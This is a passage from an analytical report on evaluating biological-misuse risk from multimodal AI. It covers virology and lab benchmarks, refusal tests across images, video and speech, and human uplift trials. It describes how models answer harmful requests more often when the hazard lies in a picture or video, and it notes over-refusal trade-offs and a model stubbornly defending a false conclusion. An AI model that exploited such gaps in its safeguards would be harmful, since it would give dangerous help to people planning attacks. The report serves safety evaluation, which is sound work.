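The total is 20% if $x$ is zero, 38% if $x$ is 30%, and 82% if $x$ is 100%. The published score is therefore compatible with almost any level of performance on the full test, and it equals the full score only if Beam does as well with images as with text. For this reason, Reflection warns readers not to treat the result as performance on the complete benchmark.

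The expert virologists scored 21.1% on the text-only subset, close to their 22.1% on the original test. The comparison is rough because the versions differ, but it suggests that images make little difference to how hard the questions are for virologists, who have spent years looking at real cultures. A model may have learned much more from text than from pictures, so the same result may not hold for it.

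A text-only assistant may still be able to help without the image, because the user can describe what she sees, though a novice may leave out the detail that matters. The 107 text-only questions don't test how well a description can replace an image, because their writers never had to describe one.

The subset is still good evidence about written knowledge. Beam tied for third among 13 downloadable models, and the leader, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. If Brent and McKelvey are right that words can convey most of the knowledge needed for dangerous laboratory work, these scores are already a serious concern. They are much less useful for deciding whether giving a model camera input would increase the risk.

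### LabOPBench

Researchers can also use harmless material to test how well a model judges an experiment from pictures. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) contains 756 questions in ordinary chemistry and materials science. Each question combines a short account of an experiment with evidence such as a photograph, an instrument screen or a microscope image. The model has to work out what is happening, why, or what to do next. This closely resembles helping a novice who photographs a failed step, so the benchmark is a reasonable proxy for that skill.

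Twenty-two people with at least three years of laboratory experience wrote the questions from real laboratory materials, and two other experts reviewed each one. The mix of questions is uneven. Organic chemistry accounts for 664 questions, and 201 of those concern thin-layer chromatography, a routine technique that separates the components of a mixture on a coated plate. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how well a model interprets those plates.

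Eight multimodal models scored between 28.8% (Intern-S1-Pro) and 45.8% (Claude Opus 4.7). To compare them with people, Li and colleagues gave 100 of the organic chemistry questions to five undergraduates and five PhD-level participants, all with practical laboratory experience. Li and colleagues also tested the models on the same 100 questions with the wrong images.

| Who answered the 100 questions | Correct images | Wrong images |
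| --- | --- | --- |
| PhD participants, average | 45.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Eight models, average | 37.5% | 19.3% |
| Undergraduates, average | 31.0% | Not tested |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 26.9% | 13.9% |

The best models were clearly ahead of the undergraduates, whose individual scores ranged from 27.4% to 34.4%. The gap between the best model and the PhD participants is much less certain, because the PhD group had only five people and one of them scored 40.8%, lower than Claude Opus 4.7. Neither human group could use the internet or reference books. An undergraduate with a search engine would be a better baseline for uplift, and the study doesn't show what an undergraduate could do with one of these models.

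The 43.7% score is the share of available points earned, not the share of questions answered correctly. Each answer receives up to three points, and one that reaches the correct judgement but omits an important detail or step receives two. Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks on 17 of the 100 questions, GPT-5.5 on 11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6. Most of their points came from incomplete or partly correct answers, which might be enough for an experienced chemist but could leave a beginner stuck.

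Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked all the answers, including their own. Human experts checked about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, and the experts' average score in each subject area was within 1.4 percentage points of the AI markers'. This supports Claude's score, but the two markers may still have favoured their own answers, which the experts didn't check.

Models had overtaken every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, but on LabOPBench they trailed the PhD participants slightly. The two benchmarks differ in subject, scoring and how they chose their experts, and GPT-5.5 did well on the virology test with images included, so the gap doesn't establish that images are still a weakness. Measuring how much images matter would require a test that varies only the images.

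### What happens when the image is wrong

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test, a modality ablation, by keeping the text of each question and replacing its images with images from other questions on the same narrow topic. For example, a question about one chromatography plate came with a picture of a different plate. The average score across the eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, with each model losing between 12.9 and 24.0 points.

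The fall shows that the models' answers depended on the images, because changing the images would have made little difference if the models had used only the text and general knowledge. The scoring rules help to explain the remaining 19.3%. A scientifically plausible answer that misses the point of the particular case can receive at most half a point out of three, or 17%. The average with the wrong images is close to what a model would earn by always giving sensible generic advice.

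But the fall of 18.2 points probably overstates how much the correct images contributed. A wrong image removes useful information and can also supply false information. Suppose the bicycle owner asks why her wheel rubs and accidentally sends a photograph of a different wheel with a broken spoke. The model may blame the spoke, although it might have given a better answer with no photograph.

Let $M$ be the score with matching images, $N$ the score with no images and $W$ the score with wrong images. Then

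$$M - W = (M - N) + (N - W)$$

The first bracket is how much the correct images raise the score, and the second is how much the wrong ones lower it. Li and colleagues measured $M$ and $W$ but not $N$. If the models would have scored 28% without images, the correct images added 9.5 points and the wrong ones took away 8.7. If they would have scored 19.3%, the whole fall comes from losing the useful information in the correct images.

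The measured fall could also understate how much the correct images helped, because the replacement images came from the same topic and may have given clues about the kind of experiment. If the models would have scored only 15% without any image, the correct images contributed 22.5 points, more than the measured fall. This seems less likely, since the question text already describes the experiment, but only testing the models without images could rule it out.

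When a benchmark is run without its images, many questions still refer to them, and a model that replies that it can't find an image would score zero even if it could have given a useful answer from the text. The evaluator should therefore tell the model that no image is available and ask for its best answer. For assessing uplift, it would be even more useful to replace each image with a novice's written description. This is what a text-only assistant would receive, so the difference between scores with descriptions and scores with images would show what the novice gains from being able to send a photograph.

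Two experts reviewed the imperfect answers from the three best models and assigned error labels where they could identify a clear cause. Misreading or overlooking evidence made up 40.0% of the labels, and conclusions or advice that conflicted with the evidence made up 35.8%. In one case, the model mistook a normally prepared chromatography plate for a badly prepared one and so identified the wrong cause. These percentages are shares of labels, not answers, and 107 of the 266 imperfect answers received no label. Still, they suggest that better image recognition alone would fix only part of the problem, since many errors arose in deciding what the evidence implied.

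### From photographs to video

A photograph shows the result of a step, while a video can also show the order in which someone did things, how long she waited and when something began to change. These details matter for a system meant to correct a person as she works, but LabOPBench doesn't test them because each question concerns a single moment.

Results on video are much weaker. The average score on the video tasks in Claw-Eval, a benchmark released in April 2026, was 10.7% by its strict measure. That result may soon be out of date, given how fast the virology scores rose. A strict measure can also understate the help a user receives. For example, a system might fail a bicycle repair task but correctly point out that the chain came off before the gear slipped, which could save the owner an hour.

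LABSHIELD's 164 laboratory tasks are closer to the setting that matters here. They are enough to detect large differences between models but not small ones. If a model passes half the tasks, the standard error of its score is about four percentage points, so a lead of three or four points over another model could easily be due to the choice of tasks.

ExpVid uses films of experiments, and the meaning of a good score on such a benchmark depends on where the films come from. People who film an experiment to teach others usually choose a clear angle, good lighting and a competent demonstrator, and they edit out the waiting and the mistakes. A model that understands these films well might be able to turn an expert's recording into lessons, but to correct a novice it would have to notice, in unedited footage, mistakes that the novice doesn't recognise. To test that, an evaluator would need recordings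 of beginners doing harmless tasks badly, with expert notes on when each mistake first became visible.

### Epoch AI's critique and SecureBio's response

Even a perfect score on a benchmark with excellent images and video would not show whether a model could help an amateur cause harm. Ho and Berg examined the biological risk assessments of eight AI companies in June 2025 and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most public benchmarks were close to saturation, and the companies had published too little about their other tests for outsiders to judge what those tests measured.

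They consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other two common benchmarks, WMDP and LAB-Bench. WMDP resembles a science quiz. Some LAB-Bench questions ask models to find errors that the question writers inserted into published laboratory instructions. It is unclear how closely these errors resemble real mistakes, and an attacker could look up the correct instructions.

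Ho and Berg mainly argue that benchmark results are more informative when models do badly. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to provide much help with it. If a model does well, it may be able to help, or the benchmark may have left out whatever makes the real work difficult. They name two obstacles in particular, manual skill and access to a suitable laboratory, that existing tests barely address, and adding photographs to a benchmark doesn't fix that.

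Ho and Berg don't think these gaps make the risk negligible, because some tacit knowledge isn't manual and many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore considered Anthropic largely justified in adding stronger safeguards as a precaution.

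SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* addresses the same objection, that benchmarks don't measure the obstacles attackers face in the real world. Its author agrees that studies of people doing biological tasks with AI would be the strongest evidence, but argues that benchmarks have an important place in a hierarchy of evidence that begins with theoretical arguments.

The two positions are fairly close, and the case for benchmarks is partly practical. SecureBio had access to the early versions of GPT-5.5 for only a week, which is enough time to run thousands of questions but not to train and observe groups of novices. Researchers can also strengthen a benchmark without a full human trial. Cai, for example, describes a test of AI-generated lab instructions in a real laboratory. That shows the instructions can work, but not that a beginner could follow them.

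### What a single question leaves out

Good benchmark questions need clear answers, which makes them easier than real requests. Li and colleagues told their question writers to choose images in which the important details were reasonably easy to see, to provide enough background, and to discard questions that remained ambiguous. These rules make the marking fair, but they also exclude the blurred or badly lit photographs that a novice might take, and those in which the crucial part is just outside the frame. A useful assistant would sometimes have to ask for another photograph, but the models in this study had one chance to answer and were told to give a single main cause.

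The writers also described each experiment in accurate technical language, whereas a beginner may not know the terms and may not mention a skipped step. Researchers have tested novices on benchmark questions with AI help, which shows whether they can use the answers, but those novices still start from a question an expert wrote.

Follow-up questions can help or make things worse. Three biologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with early versions of GPT-5.5. One version correctly interpreted two figures from an unpublished study, which is impressive because it can't have seen a published discussion of them. But it also misinterpreted a scientific paper and, when the expert asked further questions, kept defending its false conclusion until the expert pointed out the error. A novice probably wouldn't have noticed the error, and the repeated confident answers might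 have made her more certain of the false conclusion.

Errors can also accumulate over a long task, but each LabOPBench question starts with a correct account of the experiment so far, whatever the model answered on the previous question. In a real project, a model that misreads a photograph may base later advice on the misreading, and the novice may end up trying to fix a problem that the advice created. But a real user can also see that the advice didn't work and try something else. A score that averages separate questions captures neither effect, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how a model would perform over a week of work.

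## Refusal tests: whether safe behaviour in text carries over to other modalities

A capable model gives someone planning harm little help if it refuses to answer. Developers train models to refuse some requests, but a model that refuses a typed request may answer the same request when part of it is conveyed by an image, audio or video.

Suppose a cyclist writes that she plans to ride 60 kilometres, attaches a photograph of her gear and asks for suggestions. The question and photograph are both innocent, but the gear doesn't include a helmet, and a good answer would point this out. To do so, the model has to recognise what is in the picture, notice that a helmet is missing, connect this to the ride and treat it as a safety problem. If she had typed that she was riding without a helmet, the model would only have to do the last step.

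*When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,013 everyday questions, each paired with a photograph. In 1,070 of these pairs, the photograph and question together reveal a risk. The model must identify and explain the risk, so a bare refusal counts as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 57.2%, and the average was 30.7%. People who graded the answers in more detail found that Claude had answered about 40% of the risky questions without any warning. Newer models may do better.

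These users mean no harm and mostly endanger themselves. A warning is the right response to the cyclist, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to hurt others. The benchmark is still relevant to harmful planning, because a model must detect the risk in a picture before it can refuse a malicious request that depends on that risk.

### Removing the picture

Lou and colleagues also tested three open models with no image, a comparison that LabOPBench lacked. They used 400 of the pairs, half of them risky. The table shows how often each model gave a correct warning on the risky ones.

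| Model | With photograph | Without photograph | With written caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 32.0% | 24.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.0% | 23.5% | 27.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 28.5% | 22.0% | 18.5% |

Each model's score fell by 6.5 to 9.5 points when the photographs were removed, so the models kept about three-quarters of their scores without them. This is surprising, since the team wrote the questions so that nobody could reasonably infer the risk from the text. The wording of some questions may still reveal the risk, or the models may list general precautions that happen to include the right one.

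When captions replaced the photographs, two of the three models did worse, and one of them, InternVL, did worse than with neither. The third gained 4.5 points, but with 200 questions a difference that size could easily be chance. An AI model wrote the captions without seeing the questions, and Lou and colleagues think it left out small details on which the risk depended. A caption of the cyclist's photograph might list everything in it without mentioning that the helmet is missing. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a text model given captions will behave like a multimodal model given the pictures.

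The models may have known the relevant safety rules. When shown the rules as written statements, they correctly judged over 80% to be true. But "true" was always the right answer, so a model that tends to agree would also have scored well.

### Why a picture may not trigger a refusal

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-modal safety drift" to mean that innocent-looking text becomes unsafe when combined with an image. In the paper's pilot, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the harm, but to only 53.3% when the hazard was in the image.

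Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, seemed to overlook the important part of the picture in 37% of the 200 unsafe responses examined. For example, when a user asked how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, the model wrote a cheerful invitation, although the photograph showed that the friend had one arm. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky content but didn't treat it as a risk. When asked for a slogan for someone planning to eat all the food in a picture within a day, it wrote one about eating 1,000 burgers. Better image recognition would help with the piano request but probably not with the slogan request.

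To find out why this happens, Xiao and colleagues compared requests that had the same picture and intent but different wording. The model's internal activity was similar in how it represented their meaning, but openly harmful words pushed it much further towards refusal. The team measured how the activity differed between harmful written requests that the model refused and picture-dependent ones that it answered. They refined this difference and added it to the model's activity as it processed new requests. On SIUO, a test in which the text and image are each harmless on their own, unsafe responses fell from 46.7% to 19.8%.

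A model that refused everything would also give fewer unsafe responses, so the team measured how many responses were both safe and helpful. That share rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. The model could evidently handle many of these requests safely, but the pictures hadn't triggered that behaviour. The team tested only open, fairly small models, so the explanation may not hold for leading commercial systems.

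The size of the gap also depends on the test. On another benchmark, HoliSafe, the same Qwen model had these rates of unsafe responses before the intervention:

| Text | Image | Unsafe responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innocent | Innocent | 56.7% |
| Innocent | Unsafe | 92.5% |
| Harmful | Innocent | 33.3% |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 27.1% |

The pattern matches the pilot, but the model did much worse on openly harmful text than the 98.3% in the pilot. This may be partly because Xiao and colleagues scored HoliSafe by searching for refusal words. An answer that gave a sensible warning without those words would count as unsafe, so the reported rates of unsafe answers are probably too high.

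### Video and speech

In *Video-SafetyBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with video. They made 1,132 ten-second videos and paired each with two questions, one openly harmful and one that referred to the harmful part only as something shown in the video. Across 24 models, the average rate of harmful answers was 39.1% for the openly harmful questions and 67.2% for the neutrally worded ones. The rate rose from 14.8% to 43.3% for GPT-4o and from 7.8% to 19.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which have long been superseded.

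Harmful answers also became more common as models received more frames from each video. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the rate on the neutrally worded questions rose from 66.9% with one frame to 77.2% with 64. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a risk that comes from the sequence of frames. But the model may simply have processed the request more accurately with more frames. A model that can't identify what a video shows will often give a harmless answer by accident.

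Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, tried to separate safety from incomprehension. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 combinations of text, images, video and speech, and asked each model to describe what it had received. They counted only the requests it had understood:

$$\text{Harmful answer rate} = \frac{\text{requests understood and answered harmfully}}{\text{requests understood}}$$

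If a model understands 60 of 100 spoken requests and answers 18 of those 60 harmfully, its rate of harmful answers is 30%, rather than 18%, when only understood requests are counted. This correction can skew comparisons between modalities, because the requests a model understands as video may be simpler than those it understands as text.

All 11 models tested had lower safety scores when requests combined text and speech with an image or video than when they came in a single modality. Gemini 3 Pro answered 6.8% of single-modality requests harmfully, compared with 27.5% of the combined requests. For the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 7.3% and 11.3%, so newer models are not always safer.

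Pan and colleagues also tested whether safety training in one modality carries over to others. They trained MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small model chosen because it was unsafe, on existing sets of safety examples. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers before and after training on two of these sets.

| Added safety training | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
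| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text examples | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Image-and-text examples | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

Safety training on text carried over only partly to other modalities. Training on images with text helped much more, even with speech, but the model still gave harmful answers to a quarter of the most complex requests.

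The requests in this benchmark are openly harmful, as noted in *MCBench* (2026), a separate safety test for models that process vision, audio and speech together. They are therefore a poor guide to how models treat ordinary spoken questions. Adversarial studies, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards, have found weaknesses in both text and images, and which is weaker can change between versions of a model.

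### Two error rates

A refusal test has two error rates, the share of harmful requests that the model answers and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The table shows four hypothetical models that each receive 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers everything | 100 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 900 |
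| Refuses everything | 0 (0%) | 900 (100%) | 100 |
| Cautious | 5 (5%) | 180 (20%) | 815 |
| Selective | 20 (20%) | 9 (1%) | 971 |

If an evaluator reports only how many harmful requests each model answers, the model that refuses everything looks perfect. Overall accuracy is misleading too, because the model that answers everything scores higher than the cautious one. The cautious model answers 15 fewer harmful requests than the selective model but refuses 171 more harmless ones. The extra caution might be worthwhile if the harmful requests were about weapons that could kill thousands, but not if they were about stealing bicycles.

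Lou and colleagues found this trade-off when they trained Llama-3.2-Vision on VLGuard, the source of the image-and-text examples that worked so well for MiniCPM. The share of harmless requests Llama handled properly fell from 94% to 54.5%, because it began refusing many of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 5.5 points from the same training. A written instruction to refuse unsafe questions lowered Llama's score on harmless requests to 67%, while Qwen still handled all of them properly and gave more correct warnings on the risky ones.

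Pan and colleagues' benchmark couldn't have detected whether MiniCPM became overcautious in this way, because all the requests are harmful. Video-SafetyBench has the same limitation, so a model that refused every question about a video would get a perfect score on it.

### Requests for instructional pictures

Image generators raise a different problem, because the request is usually plain text and the harm lies in what the picture helps someone do. A diagram of a dangerous procedure may contain nothing violent or obscene. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 image generators 669 requests for pictures of this kind. On average, the generators refused 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.4%.

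These requests include guides and diagrams, but also forged records, imitation app screens and persuasive posters. The averages combine them all, so the refusal rate for instructional pictures alone could be higher or lower. The test also included no harmless requests for comparison, although the generators refused so few requests that they are unlikely to be overcautious.

Three AI models rated how well each picture would serve its harmful purpose, on a scale from 1 to 5. The image generators' average scores ranged from 3.46 to 4.20, and the ratings agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 300 pictures. The raters considered whether a picture was readable, coherent and suited to its purpose, but nobody tested whether the instructions worked, so a clear diagram with two steps in the wrong order could still score well. People also judged that the pictures supported harmful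 purposes better than equivalent text did, but this too was a judgement about appearance.

A developer can also check pictures after the model generates them. Zhu and colleagues tested five existing safety detectors on 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of similar types. From the pictures alone, the detectors caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful ones. A new method that checks separately for each type of harmful purpose caught 90.8%, with no false alarms. Because the test included only 200 harmless pictures, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5%.

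### When a failure to refuse matters

Answering a harmful request adds to the risk only if the answer is correct and useful. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful written requests, and 80% of those answers would work. It gives useful help with 4 requests in every 100. If the same model answers 25% of harmful requests that include a photograph, but only 20% of those answers would work, it gives useful help with 5 in every 100. The model answers five times as many of the requests with photographs, but gives useful help with only one more per 100.

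The gap would matter much more if the answers about photographs were as good as the written ones, because useful help would then rise to 20 in every 100. Refusal tests can't show whether they are as good, since the judges decide whether an answer is harmful without testing whether it works. An evaluator would need experts to grade the answers that get through and compare them with what the planner could find through a search engine.

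Many requests that could help a planner also have no clear right response. A planner whose laboratory work has failed can send a photograph of the result and ask what went wrong, just as a student would. Refusing would fail the student, but answering may help someone dangerous. The photograph and question could be identical in both cases, so even a model that understood the picture perfectly would need to know something about the user or the earlier conversation to tell them apart.

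## Human trials, from plans on paper to work at the bench

Refusal and capability tests end when the model has answered, but a human trial continues until someone has tried to use the answer. Researchers have run such trials on written attack plans, biology questions and, more recently, work in real laboratories, where pictures and live guidance seem most likely to matter. One team tried out live video and voice but dropped them before its main experiment.

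### Attack plans from 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, January 2024) describes an exercise from the summer of 2023 in which researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. The 12 main teams had three members each and worked on four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a text chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend at most 80 hours on the plan.

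Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The main measure, viability, combined a plan's biological score $B$ with its operational score $O$:

$$\text{Viability} = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. Its viability score was 2.37, lower than the ordinary average of those two scores, 2.88. The formula penalises uneven plans because a real attack would need both the biology and the operations to work.

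Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

These scores reflect the chatbots' refusals as well as their knowledge. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The other refused less often, but its users lost time checking its answers.

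A team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different backgrounds, all with chatbots. Two had little experience of biology or AI and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was expert in using chatbots and scored 5.24, the highest of all. However, its biological score came mainly from careful reading of academic papers, and its plan did not go through the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

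### What 12 teams can detect

The exercise was too small to show that AI doesn't help with planning an attack, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of that. The teams' scores varied so much that only a gap of at least about 1.0 point would have been statistically significant, so a half-point improvement from using a chatbot could easily have gone unnoticed. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better.

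The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap of 0.22 instead of 1.0 would take about (1.0/0.22)² ≈ 21 times as many teams, or roughly 250. Mouton and colleagues suggest making future exercises more sensitive by testing more models, involving more researchers and removing unhelpful sources of variation.

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the chatbots had truly improved plans by 1.0 point, this exercise would have found a significant difference only about half the time.

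The result is now mostly of historical interest because the chatbots date from 2023 and handled only text. It also covers only planning, not the laboratory work, which Mouton and colleagues expected to be harder.

### Novices with written questions

Results on written tasks were very different with newer models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on questions from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest task. Some novices could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

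On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. On a similar test about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Novices' reported accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI, roughly a 3.5-fold increase and a large effect. The paper's abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the reported figure.

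The comparison with experts somewhat overstates how well the novices did, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology test. The results on most of the sets also come from ten people without science degrees, who alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and did the long coding and design tasks.

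AI gave no measurable advantage on one long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given all the novices the key scientific paper in advance, and think this explains the result. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from AI helping novices find the right source, and a planner who already had that source wouldn't need that help.

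The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Novices with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, acting on a confident wrong answer could waste a week of work.

Several of the sets include questions with images, but Zhang and colleagues report their results by set, not by modality, so the study can't show whether the novices gained more from AI on those questions. It also doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to physical work.

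### The red button at Los Alamos

In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to test whether voice and camera input would help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the outcome.

While preparing the study, the team gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could take in and return video, sound and text. The volunteers generally found the interface distracting and ended up relying on text, although the researchers had expected untrained people to respond better to speech and video than to written instructions. Some complained that the assistant interrupted them with questions too often or that its voice annoyed them, and some had trouble positioning the camera to show their workspace.

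The model also frequently gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The advice might suit laboratory machines in general, but it was wrong for the one they were using. A novice would have trouble recognizing this error because she may assume she just can't find the button.

For the experiment itself, the team switched to o1, a reasoning model that participants used through typed prompts. This seemed to solve the problems, although participants said its long answers slowed them down. But the switch changed both the model and the modality, so it doesn't show whether the camera or the earlier model caused them. The multimodal interface was also less polished than OpenAI's public products. The team still expects vision, video and voice to be essential in an assistant for low-skilled users.

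Ten laboratory employees with no bench experience then took part in the pilot. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use o1. They had three days to put a supplied gene into bacteria, get the bacteria to make a protein, and prepare a sample in which an instrument could detect the protein. Anyone who failed could start again once.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
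| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The paper's account of the second attempt is inconsistent. According to the text, one more person in the internet group finished, which would make two, but the total is given as three. The table of individual results shows two more people finishing, one of them without any confirmed protein.

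Even the clearest gap, three against one on the first attempt, is weak evidence. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the later results don't measure what novices can do without expert help.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off.

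The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Using harmless substitutes, they worked on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no written method or technical instruction. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

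The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
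| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both predictions were too high, especially the one for the AI group.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could not rule out a considerable benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from a baseline of 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

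The result for growing cells is the most suggestive. Participants with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed significance on a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, with 79.7% succeeding with AI and 62.5% without it. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and AI may have affected who did.

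More than half of the internet group also learned to grow cells without a teacher. This counts against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge, since many people had expected the technique to require a mentor.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. In that model, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These analyses fit a modest benefit better than no benefit, but the 21 leads are not separate pieces of evidence because the same people contributed to many of the steps.

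If the chance of success at each of three stages rose 1.4 times, the chance of completing all three would rise about 2.7 times. The trial found no sign of such a gain on its three core tasks, but its 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 times only just excludes it.

The trial also provides evidence that success at one stage is related to success at another. In the internet group, 18.4% assembled the DNA and 11.8% produced the virus. If these successes were unrelated, about 2.2% of the group would have managed both, but 6.6% completed all three core tasks. Multiplying the two pass rates would therefore have underestimated the result by about two-thirds.

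### Why written gains shrank at the bench

Both this trial and Zhang and colleagues' study used leading models from 2025. AI raised novices' scores on the written virology test more than fivefold, but made no clear difference to whether participants completed the laboratory work. The studies had different participants and tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it is a strong reason not to infer laboratory uplift directly from written scores, even when the scores come from novices rather than models.

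Some explanations come from the bench trial, where the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but did worse on assembling DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Sending a photograph could help novices who don't know what to ask, but it does little to help them recognize a wrong answer.

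By the end of the study, participants with AI thought it had helped them less than they had thought in the second week, so they did not simply need time to get used to the models either. Those without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial is not a worst-case estimate, because participants could work only during the sessions, and a determined group might choose more capable members and practise for longer. In other ways a real attempt would be harder, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project.

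### What the uploaded photographs can't show

Participants with AI could send images to the models, and 60% did so at least once. The true share may be higher, because this figure covers only the OpenAI and Google models. The data from Claude didn't include uploaded files. The number of images a participant uploaded did not predict success at growing cells. For each standard increase in uploads, the odds of success changed by a factor of 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.52.

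Images may still help. The trial randomly assigned access to AI, but participants decided whether to send photographs. Someone whose cells keep dying may send dozens of pictures, while someone whose cells look healthy has little reason to send any. Frequent uploads can therefore indicate that a participant is having trouble, even if the uploads help.

Suppose 100 novices repair bicycles, and half of them are clumsy. Without photographs, a clumsy novice succeeds 40% of the time and a capable one 80%. Sending photographs raises anyone's chance by 10 points. If 40 of the clumsy novices and 10 of the capable ones send photographs, the results look like this:

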